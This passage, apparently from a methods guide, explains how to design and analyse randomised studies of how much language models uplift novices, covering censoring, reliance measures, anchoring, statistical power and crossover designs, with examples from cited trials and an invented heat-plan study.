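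### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The laboratory study by Hong and colleagues shows how much the answers can differ in real data. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran it, gave participants 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours in total). Only nine of the 153 novices completed the main sequence of three tasks (5.2% of the model arm and 6.6% of the internet arm), so different results for one or two people could have reversed which arm did better.

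Participants in the model arm succeeded at growing cells, one of the three tasks, about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues found no clear difference in speed on the other tasks or on the whole sequence. Participants could work on several tasks in parallel, so the dates partly reflect how they organised their weeks.

A longer trial would have helped only participants who were still making progress. Active Site lists the compressed timeframe among the likely reasons for the low success in both arms, and Hong and colleagues suggest longer study periods or larger pilots in future. More of the model arm reached almost every intermediate step, but this does not show that more of them would have finished with extra time. On a task that involved assembling DNA, the model arm led at every step except the last, where 16% succeeded, compared with 18% of the internet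 arm. Bad advice may have been part of the obstacle, since *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that the models were frequently wrong.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which shares information between tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. They estimate that access to a language model makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1 (no effect), but they put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. The estimate also applies only to success within eight weeks. If the language model only made people faster, the ratio could be anywhere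 from 1 upwards, depending on when the trial ended.

### Speed on a fixed research task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that expresses a difference in performance as a difference in time. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing AI model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

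The target was the level the Opus 4.6 group had reached by the end. If one group's curve is not the other's stretched over time, a lower target would give a different speed-up. METR's result also comes from a single task, and the pilot was meant to develop a method for measuring uplift among researchers, not novices.

The task suited the method because it had an objective score. A computer can time the program after each change, which shows when one group passes the other's final level. The heat plan has no such score, so the organisers can only find out when novices come close to the experts, and any doubts about that closeness also apply to the speed-up.

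Everyone in the pilot used AI, so the figure of 1.8 compares one model with another and doesn't measure how much either adds to unaided work. Recruiting people to work without AI would have been hard, judging by the programmers in METR's earlier study who withheld tasks or declined to join.

### Interim answers and active time

Researchers can learn about several time limits from one study by collecting interim answers. In the invented study, participants could enter their current estimate and ranking on the form after 30 and 60 minutes as well as at the end, and the form could save a copy of the draft memo each time. This takes participants a minute or two. The five experts should answer at the same times, so that the organisers know how close an expert gets in 30 minutes. The experts' final answers remain the reference.

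An interim answer differs somewhat from the one the same person would have given under a shorter limit. A novice with 90 minutes can reasonably spend the first 30 reading, but one with only 30 would start estimating much sooner. METR treats the two measurements as comparable only if people's actions depend on what has already happened and not on what they expect to happen. In the invented study, the problem probably affects the comparison arm more, because novices with a chatbot get an early estimate however they plan their time. Interim answers would then overstate the uplift under a real 30-minute limit.

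METR is unsure how large this effect is in practice, and recommends telling participants their time budget and the scoring rule. The organisers should also tell them when the interim questions will come and that only the final answer counts. A larger study could measure the effect by giving some participants in each arm a real 30-minute limit.

Some practitioners also suggested to Paskov and colleagues that researchers measure sub-tasks, which still gives them data when few people finish the whole task. For the heat plan, the organisers could record when each novice first chooses years to compare, estimates the deaths expected without the plan, and adjusts for temperature. If access to the model speeds up the first two steps but not the third, a longer limit might show less uplift than the early steps suggest.

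The organisers should log active time as well as elapsed time. A novice who takes a ten-minute phone call during a 90-minute session has worked for 80 minutes. The two measures can differ much more with AI agents, because an agent may work for an hour while the person has lunch. Someone who runs three agents at once also can't easily divide the time between them. An employer who pays by the hour may care mostly about active time, but an official with a deadline cares about elapsed time. METR argues that a full account of cost should include everything the work uses, such as computing, as well as people's hours.

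### Unfinished work

To measure the time to a fixed quality, the organisers could set a target of being within 0.50 log units of the reference answer. Participants don't know the reference answer, so the organisers work out afterwards when each person reached the target. They should use the first check from which a novice's estimates *stay* within 0.50 log units, because someone who guesses 500 and then 50,000 can come close to the reference answer by luck.

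Some people will not reach the target before the session ends. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning the researchers know only that the time was longer than the limit. The invented results below show why researchers can't leave these people out.

| When novices reached the target | Comparison arm | Model arm |
|---|---|---|
| At the 30-minute check | 2 | 2 |
| At the 60-minute check | 4 | 6 |
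| At the 90-minute check | 0 | 4 |
| Not within 90 minutes | 6 | 0 |

Among those who reached the target, the average time is 50 minutes in the comparison arm and 65 in the model arm. A researcher who used only these people would report that the model slowed novices down by 15 minutes. But six people, half of the comparison arm, did not reach the target. Counting them as 90 minutes each raises the comparison arm's average to 70, which makes the model arm 5 minutes faster. Even that understates the difference, since those six would have needed more than 90 minutes.

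People who leave partway through must be handled differently. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Hong and colleagues used for their completion times, counts each person for as long as they were present. Suppose 2 of 12 novices reach the target at the first check, leaving 10/12 unfinished. One of those 10 then goes home, and 4 of the other 9 reach the target at the second check. The estimated share still unfinished is 10/12 × 5/9, or 46%.

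This assumes that the person who left had the same prospects as those who stayed, which is not true of a novice who left because they were stuck. In the laboratory study, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not completing. On that count, 69% of the model arm and 55% of the internet arm succeeded at the cell-growing task, a difference just short of statistical significance. Without the 25, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant, but that comparison includes only people who chose to stay.

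### Pay and the choice of limit

A flat fee for handing in an answer rewards people for leaving early, and those in the model arm can leave earliest. Hourly pay removes the reason to hurry but doesn't reward effort. The organisers can pay everyone for the full 90 minutes, even if they stop early, and add a bonus for memos that get high marks from graders who don't know which arm each memo came from. A bonus also tempts people in the comparison arm to cheat, so it is safer in a supervised room than online. It should not depend on how closely a memo matches the panel's answers. The amount of pay matters too. METR paid programmers $50 an hour in its later study, down from $150 in the first, and believes the lower rate probably made the selection of people and tasks worse.

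If the study is meant to inform a decision, that decision should determine the time limit. For example, if an office gives its analysts a morning for this kind of work, the participants should have a morning too. If there is no such decision, the organisers can use the pilot to set the limit. They can let its eight novices work for up to four hours, ask for an estimate every half hour, and look for the point where extra time stops helping much.

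On the invented curve for the comparison arm, novices get 0.07 closer to the experts between 90 minutes and two hours, and just under 0.05 closer in the next half hour. If the task ends once another half hour would gain less than 0.05, the limit is two hours. Four programmes would then take eight hours, so organisers who want to finish in a day may settle for 90 minutes. They should fix the limit before anyone uses the model on these tasks, because the uplift on the first pair of curves is largest at 45 minutes, and a researcher who had already seen both curves could easily justify choosing that limit.

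## Whether participants reasoned or passed on the model's answer

Three novices in the model arm hand in the same estimate for the heat plan. One pasted the case file into the chat window and copied the model's number. Another asked the model how to choose comparison years and then did the calculation in the spreadsheet. The third got an estimate from the model, saw that it left out population growth, and corrected it. All three get the same similarity score, although they reached the estimate in different ways.

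The difference matters because researchers may want to make several claims about a study's result, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| People with access hand in more expert-like answers | The difference between the arms, however people arrived at their answers |
| People can judge what the model gives them | Final answers better than the model's own, especially where the model is wrong |
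| People have learned to do the task | Better work later, without the model, than people who never had it |

### The model working alone

The easiest check is a model-alone baseline, which is the score the model's answer gets with no participant involved. The organisers give the model the case file and the participants' instructions, then score its answer the same way as the participants' answers. They should repeat this perhaps 20 times per programme, because the model's answer can vary between runs.

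They should then average each run's distance from the experts' answer, rather than average the runs' answers first and measure the distance of that average. Suppose one run gives 1,600 deaths averted and another gives 4,000. In log10 units these are about 3.2 and 3.6, and their average matches the experts' 3.4. But a novice sees only one of the two answers, and each is 0.20 away from the experts'.

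The wording of the prompt also affects the model's answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models did. The organisers could therefore run the baseline once with a careful prompt and once with the participants' own opening messages, to measure how much worse the results are when novices write poor prompts.

Models working alone often beat the novices who use them. On two of Zhang and colleagues' biology question sets, models alone scored 0.492 and 0.605, while novices with access to models scored 0.253 and 0.422. Many of these novices would probably have done better by copying a good model's answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to perform better.

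There were exceptions on two other sets. On the third set, novices with models scored 0.413 and the average model 0.411. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone 0.211. Zhang and colleagues think that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on less structured questions. However, this was also one of the sets whose questions some participants had found online, which could also have raised their scores.

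People add more when the model does badly. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compares emails by people, by models and by the two combined, and reports that the combination tended to improve on the model most where the model alone scored low. People can also add something to good tools. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made stock decisions with advice from a language model and conventional software did better than the same tools did without them.

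### Relayed and corrected answers in one example

Suppose the model alone estimates that the heat plan averts about 8,000 deaths. The experts' answer is 2,500, so the model's estimate is 0.50 log units away. As before, estimates in the comparison arm are 0.60 log units away on average, and those in the model arm are 0.45 away on average.

The organisers compare each novice's final estimate with the one the model gave in that novice's chat. They count an estimate within 0.10 of the model's as passed on, because repeated runs of the model differ by about that much.

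| Final estimate | Novices | Distance to the model | Distance to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 (relayed) | 7 | 0 | 0.50 |
| About 4,000 (changed towards the experts) | 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| About 11,200 (changed away from the experts) | 2 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The uplift then splits into two parts:

uplift = (comparison arm's distance − model's distance) + (model's distance − model arm's distance)

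The uplift here is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. If all twelve novices had copied the model, it would still have been 0.10, so two-thirds of the uplift required no judgement from them. The three who moved towards the experts improved the arm's average by 0.075 and the two who moved away worsened it by 0.025, a net gain of 0.05. This second part is negative when people make the model's answers worse, as most of Zhang's novices seem to have done.

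Some of the seven may have reached 8,000 by themselves, and the comparison arm shows how often that happens. If 2 of its 12 novices give answers within 0.10 of the model's estimate without having seen it, access to the model accounts for about five of the seven. Those five may still include someone who learned a method from the model and then applied it without help.

The three estimates of 4,000 are also ambiguous, because they may not be corrections at all. A novice who first thought of 2,000, then saw the model's 8,000 and settled on 4,000 has moved *away* from the experts. One who started at 16,000 and ended at 4,000 has improved on both the first guess and the model. Researchers can tell the two apart with the weight of advice, a measure described in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025):

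weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (model's answer − first answer)

The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who copies its answer. In log units, the novice who started at 2,000 has a weight of (3.6 − 3.3)/(3.9 − 3.3) = 0.5. The novice who started at 16,000 has a weight of (3.6 − 4.2)/(3.9 − 4.2) = 2, because they moved past the model's answer.

To calculate this, the organisers need an answer that each novice gave before using the model. They could keep the chat window closed for the first 20 minutes and ask everyone in both arms for an estimate. But committing to a number first may make people copy less than they would in ordinary use. Learners may also not have a first answer to give, as *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) points out. If the first answer matches the model's, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model, a limit that *Biased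 Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes. A reasonable compromise is to ask for a first answer on only one of the four programmes, chosen at random for each novice.

A high weight of advice doesn't mean that someone was wrong to follow the model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes this point about simple counts of how often people agree with AI advice or switch to it. When a task has an answer key, researchers can count how often people reject bad advice and accept good advice. For the heat plan, they can do this only with traps, where they know what the model gets wrong.

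### Anchoring on the model's suggestions

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or suggestion one sees. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, measured it by comparing how closely people's answers matched the model's when they could see the model's answers and when they couldn't. Four policy experts assigned topics from a fixed list to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one document alone and checked another that GPT-4 had already labelled.

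With the model's suggested labels, the experts' average speed rose from 96.4 to 225 words a minute. Their agreement with the model, corrected for chance, was 43.9% without the suggestions and 71.5% with them, so seeing the labels raised agreement by about 28 points.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions biased the experts. The suggestions did influence them, but some of the changes may have been improvements, since a suggestion could have pointed an expert to a topic they would otherwise have missed. An earlier stage of the study is more concerning. Two of the experts drew up a list of topics with the model's list in front of them and ended with 12, while the other two worked without it and ended with 27. The final list that all four agreed on had 20 topics, and the model had missed five of them, including policing and surveillance. With only two people on each side, though,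 the difference between the pairs could partly reflect how finely each divided topics.

The study also shows why reference experts mustn't see the model's answers. When Choi and colleagues graded the model, 44.0% of its labels matched those of experts who had worked alone and 71.4% matched those of experts who had seen its labels, although its labels were equally good in both cases.

Following advice can raise one score while lowering another. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) reports a pilot in which 41 master's students judged whether 20 security threats to software systems, half of them bogus, were realistic. Depending on their group, students could use GPT-3.5, a diagram of the system, both or neither. The last column is the sum of the real threats they accepted and the bogus ones they rejected.

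| Group | Real threats accepted | Bogus threats accepted | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |
| Model only | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram only | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |

The students with the model mostly just accepted more threats as real, and on average they were no more accurate overall. A study that counted only the real threats would still have found uplift. Mbaka and Tuma observed that all 21 of these students took the model's first advice. The model, GPT-3.5, was weak by today's standards. A better one might have accepted fewer bogus threats, but the students would presumably have followed it just as readily.

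### What chat logs and notebooks reveal

Chat logs show what people asked for, and interviews in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026) suggest a simple way to sort the logs. Some people used the model as a teaching assistant to help them understand the problem, some as a sounding board for their own reasoning, and some as a calculator that did the work. In the invented study, two people who don't know the similarity scores could sort the model arm's 48 sessions into these categories in a few days.

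Logs alone are not enough, because a participant who asks the model for a number and then checks it in a spreadsheet looks the same as one who copies it. The organisers should also save participants' spreadsheets and notes. Evidence that participants tried to check the model's answers is not enough either. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 83.1% of the novices with models tried to verify the models' answers, yet models alone often did better than these novices.

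Records of participants' work can change the interpretation of a whole trial. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published their reading of transcripts and notebooks from Active Site's laboratory study. They looked closely at how participants chose materials and a method at a computer before starting the practical work. Of the 60 people in the model arm who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as requesting the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so it seemed that most had failed because they lacked practical skill.

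The notebooks showed that many of the 56 participants had requested a mix of right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Others had chosen the right materials but the wrong method. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked. The success rate in the practical part was therefore 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

The transcripts showed that some of the participants' apparent clumsiness came from following the models' advice, which was often wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway, so 41% may be too high for the whole group. They found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and they expect that new trials could find more uplift. If they are right, participants who simply follow instructions will do better with a newer model without becoming more skilled.

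### Finished work that its authors don't understand

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a technology company think aloud while working with an AI agent. The participants had 30 minutes to build a statistical model that predicts which employees will leave a firm. The data did not record who had left, and the instructions said so. When the agent did the task alone, it used certain variables to invent a proxy for leaving, then predicted that proxy from the same variables, so its apparent accuracy of about 90% was meaningless.

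Fifteen participants got as far as building a model. Eleven of these models had the circular flaw, and none of their builders noticed it. Two novices asked the agents to check or criticise their own work, but this didn't reveal the flaw either.

People who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but understood less of it. Participants' involvement had a rank correlation of −0.59 with the completeness of the work and 0.73 with their understanding of it. Two designers handed in complete work but could not answer any of the interviewer's questions about it.

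Ma and colleagues also report, on weaker evidence, that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Participants with a good understanding scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, a difference that chance could easily explain in such a small group. The study had no comparison arm and did not assign how much people delegated. Participants with more expertise tended to keep more control, so the correlations may partly reflect what they already knew.

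In questionnaires, seven of the 12 novices overstated how involved they would be, and none understated it. Their answers referred to their usual work, which may explain some of the gap, but the organisers of an uplift study should still trust the logs over what participants say about themselves.

### Asking for a defence and setting another task

Ma and colleagues suggest that people who assess AI-assisted work should ask its author to defend it. In the invented study, an interviewer who doesn't know which arm each novice was in could interview them for ten minutes after the last memo. "Why did you choose those comparison years?" is a useful question, but a novice may remember the model's explanation without understanding it. An answer to "What would happen to your estimate if the population had grown by 10%?" is harder to fake. The comparison arm needs the same interview, because novices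 may struggle to explain even work they did themselves.

The organisers should announce the interview to both arms or to neither. If people expect questions, they may check the model's answers more carefully than they normally would.

Having participants defend their work tests whether they understand it, but researchers have to take the model away to find out whether participants can do the next task alone. In the consultants trial, the gains did not carry over to questions answered without ChatGPT. Wiles and colleagues also asked participants how likely ChatGPT was to solve various problems. On four that it could not solve, participants who had just used it for a few hours rated its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the comparison arm did, so using it had made them worse at judging when to trust it.

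The group that performs best with help may not perform best without it. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared statistics students who had no language model, unrestricted use of one, or guided use. In the fourth practice session, the students with unrestricted use had the highest average. On the quiz without help, the guided group beat them by about 16 points and beat the students with no model by 23. The confidence intervals were wide, and the one for the 16-point difference just included zero, so the study is only weak evidence that guidance helps people learn, but it is better evidence that practice scores are a poor measure of learning.

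The invented study could add a fifth programme a week later, which everyone would work on without a model. The gap matters because people who have just lost access to AI may give up sooner, as Liu and Christian found in their trials. The comparison arm will still have an advantage, since it has already practised working without a model. If the model arm does as well or better, that is fairly strong evidence of learning, but a worse result is harder to interpret.

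### Whether relaying should count as uplift

Many people use chatbots at work by asking a question and passing on the answer, so it would be odd to disqualify a result because participants did the same. An official who gets a better memo benefits even if its author could not defend it. In misuse cases, too, a harmful plan can be dangerous even if the person holding it does not understand it.

Relaying the model's answer counts as uplift under the definition used here, which concerns the difference that access makes to performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes the term's common meaning as a change in human "capability or performance". Relaying improves performance while the model is available, but it doesn't make the person more capable.

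The distinction matters in practice because people who pass on a model's answers also pass on its mistakes. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 experiment in which 373 BCG consultants advised an imaginary company on which of its brands to develop. The designers hid crucial details in interview notes so that GPT-4 would give the wrong recommendation if someone just pasted in the material. Graders also rated how coherent the advice was.

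| Tools | Correct recommendation | Coherence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and a lesson in prompting | 60% | 7.3 |

The consultants with GPT-4 gave worse advice, but it read better. On separate creative and writing tasks that suited GPT-4, other consultants with access did much better than those without. The consultants were professionals working in their own field, so novices would probably have found the mistake even harder to spot.

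If novices mostly pass on the model's answers, a study's result will carry over only to tasks on which the model is about as good. Researchers can then predict the uplift on a new programme fairly well by running the model alone. If novices correct the model, its performance alone is a worse guide, and researchers need to test people.

The organisers should publish the model's distance alongside those of the two arms. For the heat plan, these are 0.50 for the model, 0.60 for novices without it and 0.45 for novices with it. An official who reads only the last two numbers learns that novices should have the model. An official who also has the model's distance can see that asking the model directly would have achieved most of the gain, and that 90 minutes of a novice's time reduced the distance by only another 0.05.

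## What can be concluded from few participants

In the invented study, novices' answers differ from the experts' by an average of 0.45 log units with the language model and 0.60 without it. Each average comes from twelve people, and twelve other people would have produced a different one. Before the organisers interpret the difference of 0.15, they need to know how large a difference the random draw alone could produce.

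### The interval around an uplift of 0.15

Suppose the novices' distances from the experts, averaged over the four programmes, have a standard deviation of 0.375 log units within each arm. An uplift of 0.15 is then a standardised effect of 0.40 (the difference between the arms divided by the standard deviation of scores). With n people in each arm,

standard error of the standardised effect = √(2/n)

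The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is 0.41 standard deviations for twelve people per arm. With so few people, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.07 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which is 0.85 standard deviations or 0.32 log units. The interval for the uplift therefore runs from −0.17 to 0.47 log units, which means that access could have pushed novices further from the experts by a factor of 1.5, brought them closer by a factor of 3, or had an effect anywhere in between.

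Power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant effect, meaning one whose interval excludes zero, if a true effect of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. With twelve people per arm, a study has 80% power only if the true effect is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, or 0.45 log units. A model that brought novices to expert level would reduce their distance from 0.60 to 0.30, or by 0.8 standard deviations, and the organisers would fail to detect that improvement more than half the time. To have 80% power for an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, they would need about 100 people per arm.

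### Why a significant result is probably too large

If the true effect is 0.4 standard deviations, the invented study has roughly 15% power. An estimate must be at least 0.85 to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the effect at least twofold. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) shows that such results overstate the effect in any study with less than 50% power, because an estimate equal to the true effect would not reach significance.

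For such studies, Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, suggest calculating the chance that a statistically significant estimate has the wrong sign. They also suggest calculating the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. The table gives both for the invented study, using differences in raw units.

| True effect (standard deviations) | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
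|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | 4.7 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 15% | 2.5 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 47% | 1.4 | under 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 80% | 1.1 | under 0.1% |

The ratios are somewhat higher for standardised effects. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* (Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure, 2026) explains that a small sample sometimes has an unusually low standard deviation by chance, and dividing by it inflates the standardised effect. In its simulations with a true effect of 0.5 and power below 30%, fewer than 5% of the positive significant estimates came within 25% of the true value.

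Moderately larger studies still produce significant results that overstate the true effect. With 48 people per group and a true effect of 0.35, power is about 40% and significant estimates average 1.58 times the true effect, according to *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019).

These calculations need a plausible true effect from outside the study, since the study's own estimate may be exaggerated. Gelman and Carlin show why with a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and the others 48%. The difference was significant (p = 0.015), but earlier research on sex ratios had found differences of around one percentage point. If the true difference were one point, 19% of significant results from a survey of that size would have the wrong sign, and the average size of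 significant results would be eight times the true difference.

The organisers of an uplift study should do the calculation for a range of effect sizes. A reasonable value to include is 0.4 standard deviations, because the patent lawyers' drafts improved by about that much, but some trials have found effects of around one standard deviation.

Gelman later wrote in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016) that he wouldn't usually use this method himself, because he doesn't want to summarise results by their statistical significance. In *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), Lakens finds this surprising, given how firmly the original article recommends the calculations. But Gelman's preference is compatible with that recommendation, because the exaggeration arises when people report or believe only the significant results. If the organisers commit to publishing their estimate and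 interval whatever they turn out to be, the estimate is not too large on average. Readers who hear only about studies with significant results will still see exaggerated effects.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold, p below 0.005, for new claims about the effects of AI. Detecting a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations with 80% power would then require about 170 people per arm. In a study of 24 people, the stricter threshold would produce fewer false positives, but significant estimates would be more exaggerated because they would have to be at least 1.27 standard deviations, more than three times the true effect.

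### Counting the possible assignments

The calculations so far assume that the scores roughly follow a bell curve, which researchers can't check with only twelve people. A randomisation test avoids this assumption by relying only on the random assignment of people to arms. It supposes that access made no difference to anyone's score. Each person would then have scored the same in either arm, so researchers can calculate the difference between arms that every other possible assignment would have produced.

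In a smaller study with eight people split into two arms of four, there are 70 ways to choose who gets the model. If the distances from the experts are 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 in the comparison arm and 0.30, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.55 in the model arm, the averages differ by 0.25. Only one other choice gives a difference at least as large in the model's favour. Swapping the arms in these two choices gives equally large differences in the other direction, so the two-sided p-value is 4/70, or 0.057.

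In this example, three of the four people in the model arm did better than everyone in the comparison arm, and the fourth did worse than at least one person there. If all four had done better than everyone in the comparison arm, the p-value would have been 2/70, or 0.029, which is the smallest this design can produce. With three people per arm there are only 20 possible assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10 and no result can reach significance.

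The randomization test has to reassign participants by the same procedure the researchers used. The invented study splits its 24 novices into halves by skill with AI and randomly assigns six from each half to each arm. That leaves 924 × 924 = 853,776 possible assignments, instead of the 2.7 million for an unrestricted draw. A computer can go through them all or take a random sample. So many assignments allow very small p-values, but they don't give the study more power to detect a modest effect.

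### When researchers assign whole classes

The unit of randomisation is whatever researchers assign to an arm as a whole. In the merchandising trial, it was a class of students. The 13 classes came from three degree courses. Each course provided one class for each of the four arms, and the remaining class went into the arm with both treatments.

Each of the three degree courses has one class that used ChatGPT alone and one control class. Swapping the two classes within each course gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible assignments. Even if the ChatGPT class did better in all three courses, the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 2/8, or 0.25, regardless of how many students were in each class.

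Using all 13 classes lowers the smallest possible p-value to about 0.01. Under the null hypothesis that access has no effect with or without the causal training, researchers can also reshuffle access among the classes that received the training. There are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 ways to do so, which makes 96 assignments in all. But using all the classes tests the average effect of access across both groups, not its effect on students without training.

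Classes matter because students in the same class share a teacher, a room and a time of day. The intraclass correlation, used earlier for graders, here gives the share of the variance in scores that lies between classes, ρ. With m students per class, the variance of an average is larger than under individual assignment by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The classes in the trial had 81 students on average. If ρ were only 0.02, the factor would be 2.6, and the 1,053 students would provide about as much information as 405 individually assigned ones.

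Asirvatham and colleagues calculated their standard errors from 50 groups, defined by class, mother tongue and type of high school. The calculation treats groups from the same class as independent, although they received the same treatment in the same room. The published standard errors may therefore be too small.

Chance differences between classes probably don't explain the main result. The university had assigned students to classes without regard to their preferences or past performance, and access to ChatGPT raised the graders' score by about one standard deviation. If classes typically differed by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations without any treatment, the average difference across three pairs of classes would very rarely be that large. Unlike the test with eight assignments, this argument relies on an assumption about how much classes differ. It is also much weaker for the trial's smaller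 effects.

The invented study assigns participants to arms individually, but people who work in the same supervised room share their surroundings. This is another reason to spread each arm over several sessions.

### More tasks or more people

Giving each novice more programmes also makes the result more precise, up to a point. With n people per arm and k programmes per person,

variance of the estimated uplift = 2(σ²_person + σ²_noise/k)/n + σ²_task-effect/k

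Here σ_person is how much novices differ in general skill, σ_noise is how much one novice's results vary between programmes for other reasons, and σ_task-effect is how much the true uplift differs between programmes. The standard error of the uplift is the square root of the whole expression. The last term matters only if researchers want to draw conclusions about programmes they did not test. Suppose the three σ values are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.10 log units. With four programmes, the standard deviation of a novice's average distance is √(0.09 + 0.2025/4) = 0.375, as assumed above.

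| Design | Standard error for the programmes tested | Standard error for similar programmes in general |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people per arm, one programme | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 12 people per arm, four programmes each | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 48 people per arm, all on the same programme | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 48 people per arm, each on one of four programmes | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 12 people per arm, unlimited programmes | 0.12 | 0.12 |

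Going from one programme to four cuts the standard error by about a third. After that, extra programmes help little, because they don't average out the differences between the twelve people in each arm. The second, third and fourth designs all need 96 sessions of 90 minutes. In the most precise of these, 96 people each get one of the four programmes. The main reason to give each novice several programmes instead is that recruiting and training four times as many people costs more.

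Four programmes are too few to estimate σ_task-effect well, so the last column depends heavily on the assumed value of 0.10. The organisers should publish each programme's uplift separately so readers can see how much it varies.

The standardised effect also depends on the number of programmes. An uplift of 0.15 log units is 0.40 standard deviations when each score is an average of four programmes, but 0.28 when each score comes from one. The same improvement can therefore appear as different standardised effects in two studies, which is a good reason to report raw units too.

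### Baseline tasks, pairs and crossovers

The organisers can also make the estimate more precise by measuring the novices' skill before assigning them to arms. If this baseline score has a correlation of r with the final score, adjusting for it cuts the variance of the estimate by a proportion r². With a correlation of 0.6, 24 people would be as informative as about 37 without the adjustment.

A single programme is unlikely to predict that well. With the figures above, one programme done without the model has a correlation of only 0.44 with the average of four others. Adjusting for it would make 24 people as informative as 30. But the baseline takes 24 extra sessions, the same number as recruiting six more people to do four programmes each, so it saves no working time. A 20-minute test of estimation skills that predicted results equally well would give the same benefit in much less time.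 The organisers must collect the baseline before participants learn which arm they are in, since anyone disappointed with their arm may try less hard.

Another option is to match novices in pairs with similar baseline scores and toss a coin to decide who in each pair gets the model. With twelve pairs, the researchers estimate chance variation from only twelve differences, which by itself widens the interval by about 6%. Pairing still narrows the interval overall if scores within pairs correlate above roughly 0.11. But if one novice drops out, a paired analysis must also exclude their partner.

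In a crossover design, everyone works under both conditions. Suppose each of the 24 novices does two programmes with the model and two without, and the organisers balance the order and the choice of programmes. General skill affects both halves of a person's work equally, so it cancels out when the halves are compared. If uplift is the same for everyone, the standard error falls from 0.15 to 0.45/√24 = 0.09. A study with separate arms would need about 67 people to get the same standard error.

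The drawback is carry-over, where using the model first may change how people work later without it. Novices may give up sooner, which makes the uplift look larger, or keep using a method they learned from the model, which makes it look smaller. Suppose starting with the model brings novices 0.06 closer to the experts when they later work without it. Half of the novices start with the model, so the average without it improves by 0.03 and the measured uplift falls from 0.15 to 0.12.

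The organisers couldn't detect carry-over, because they would have to compare the no-model work of the two halves of the group, and the interval for that comparison would extend 0.37 to either side of the estimate. They could analyse only the first two programmes, which carry-over can't affect, but they would lose all the benefit of the crossover. Separate arms with a short baseline test are safer for the invented study.

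Amazon used a one-way crossover to study whether a model helps people plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes three groups. One made a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. The other two worked only on the first day, one with the model and one without. No one worked without the model after using it, so methods learned from the model could not affect the unaided plans. But the study had no group that revised its plan without the model, so the improvement on the second day includes whatever people would have gained from a second day of work with a search engine.

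### One result under two priors

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, a statement of how plausible different effects were before the study. The choice of prior matters most when data are scarce, so the organisers should state at least two priors before they see the results.

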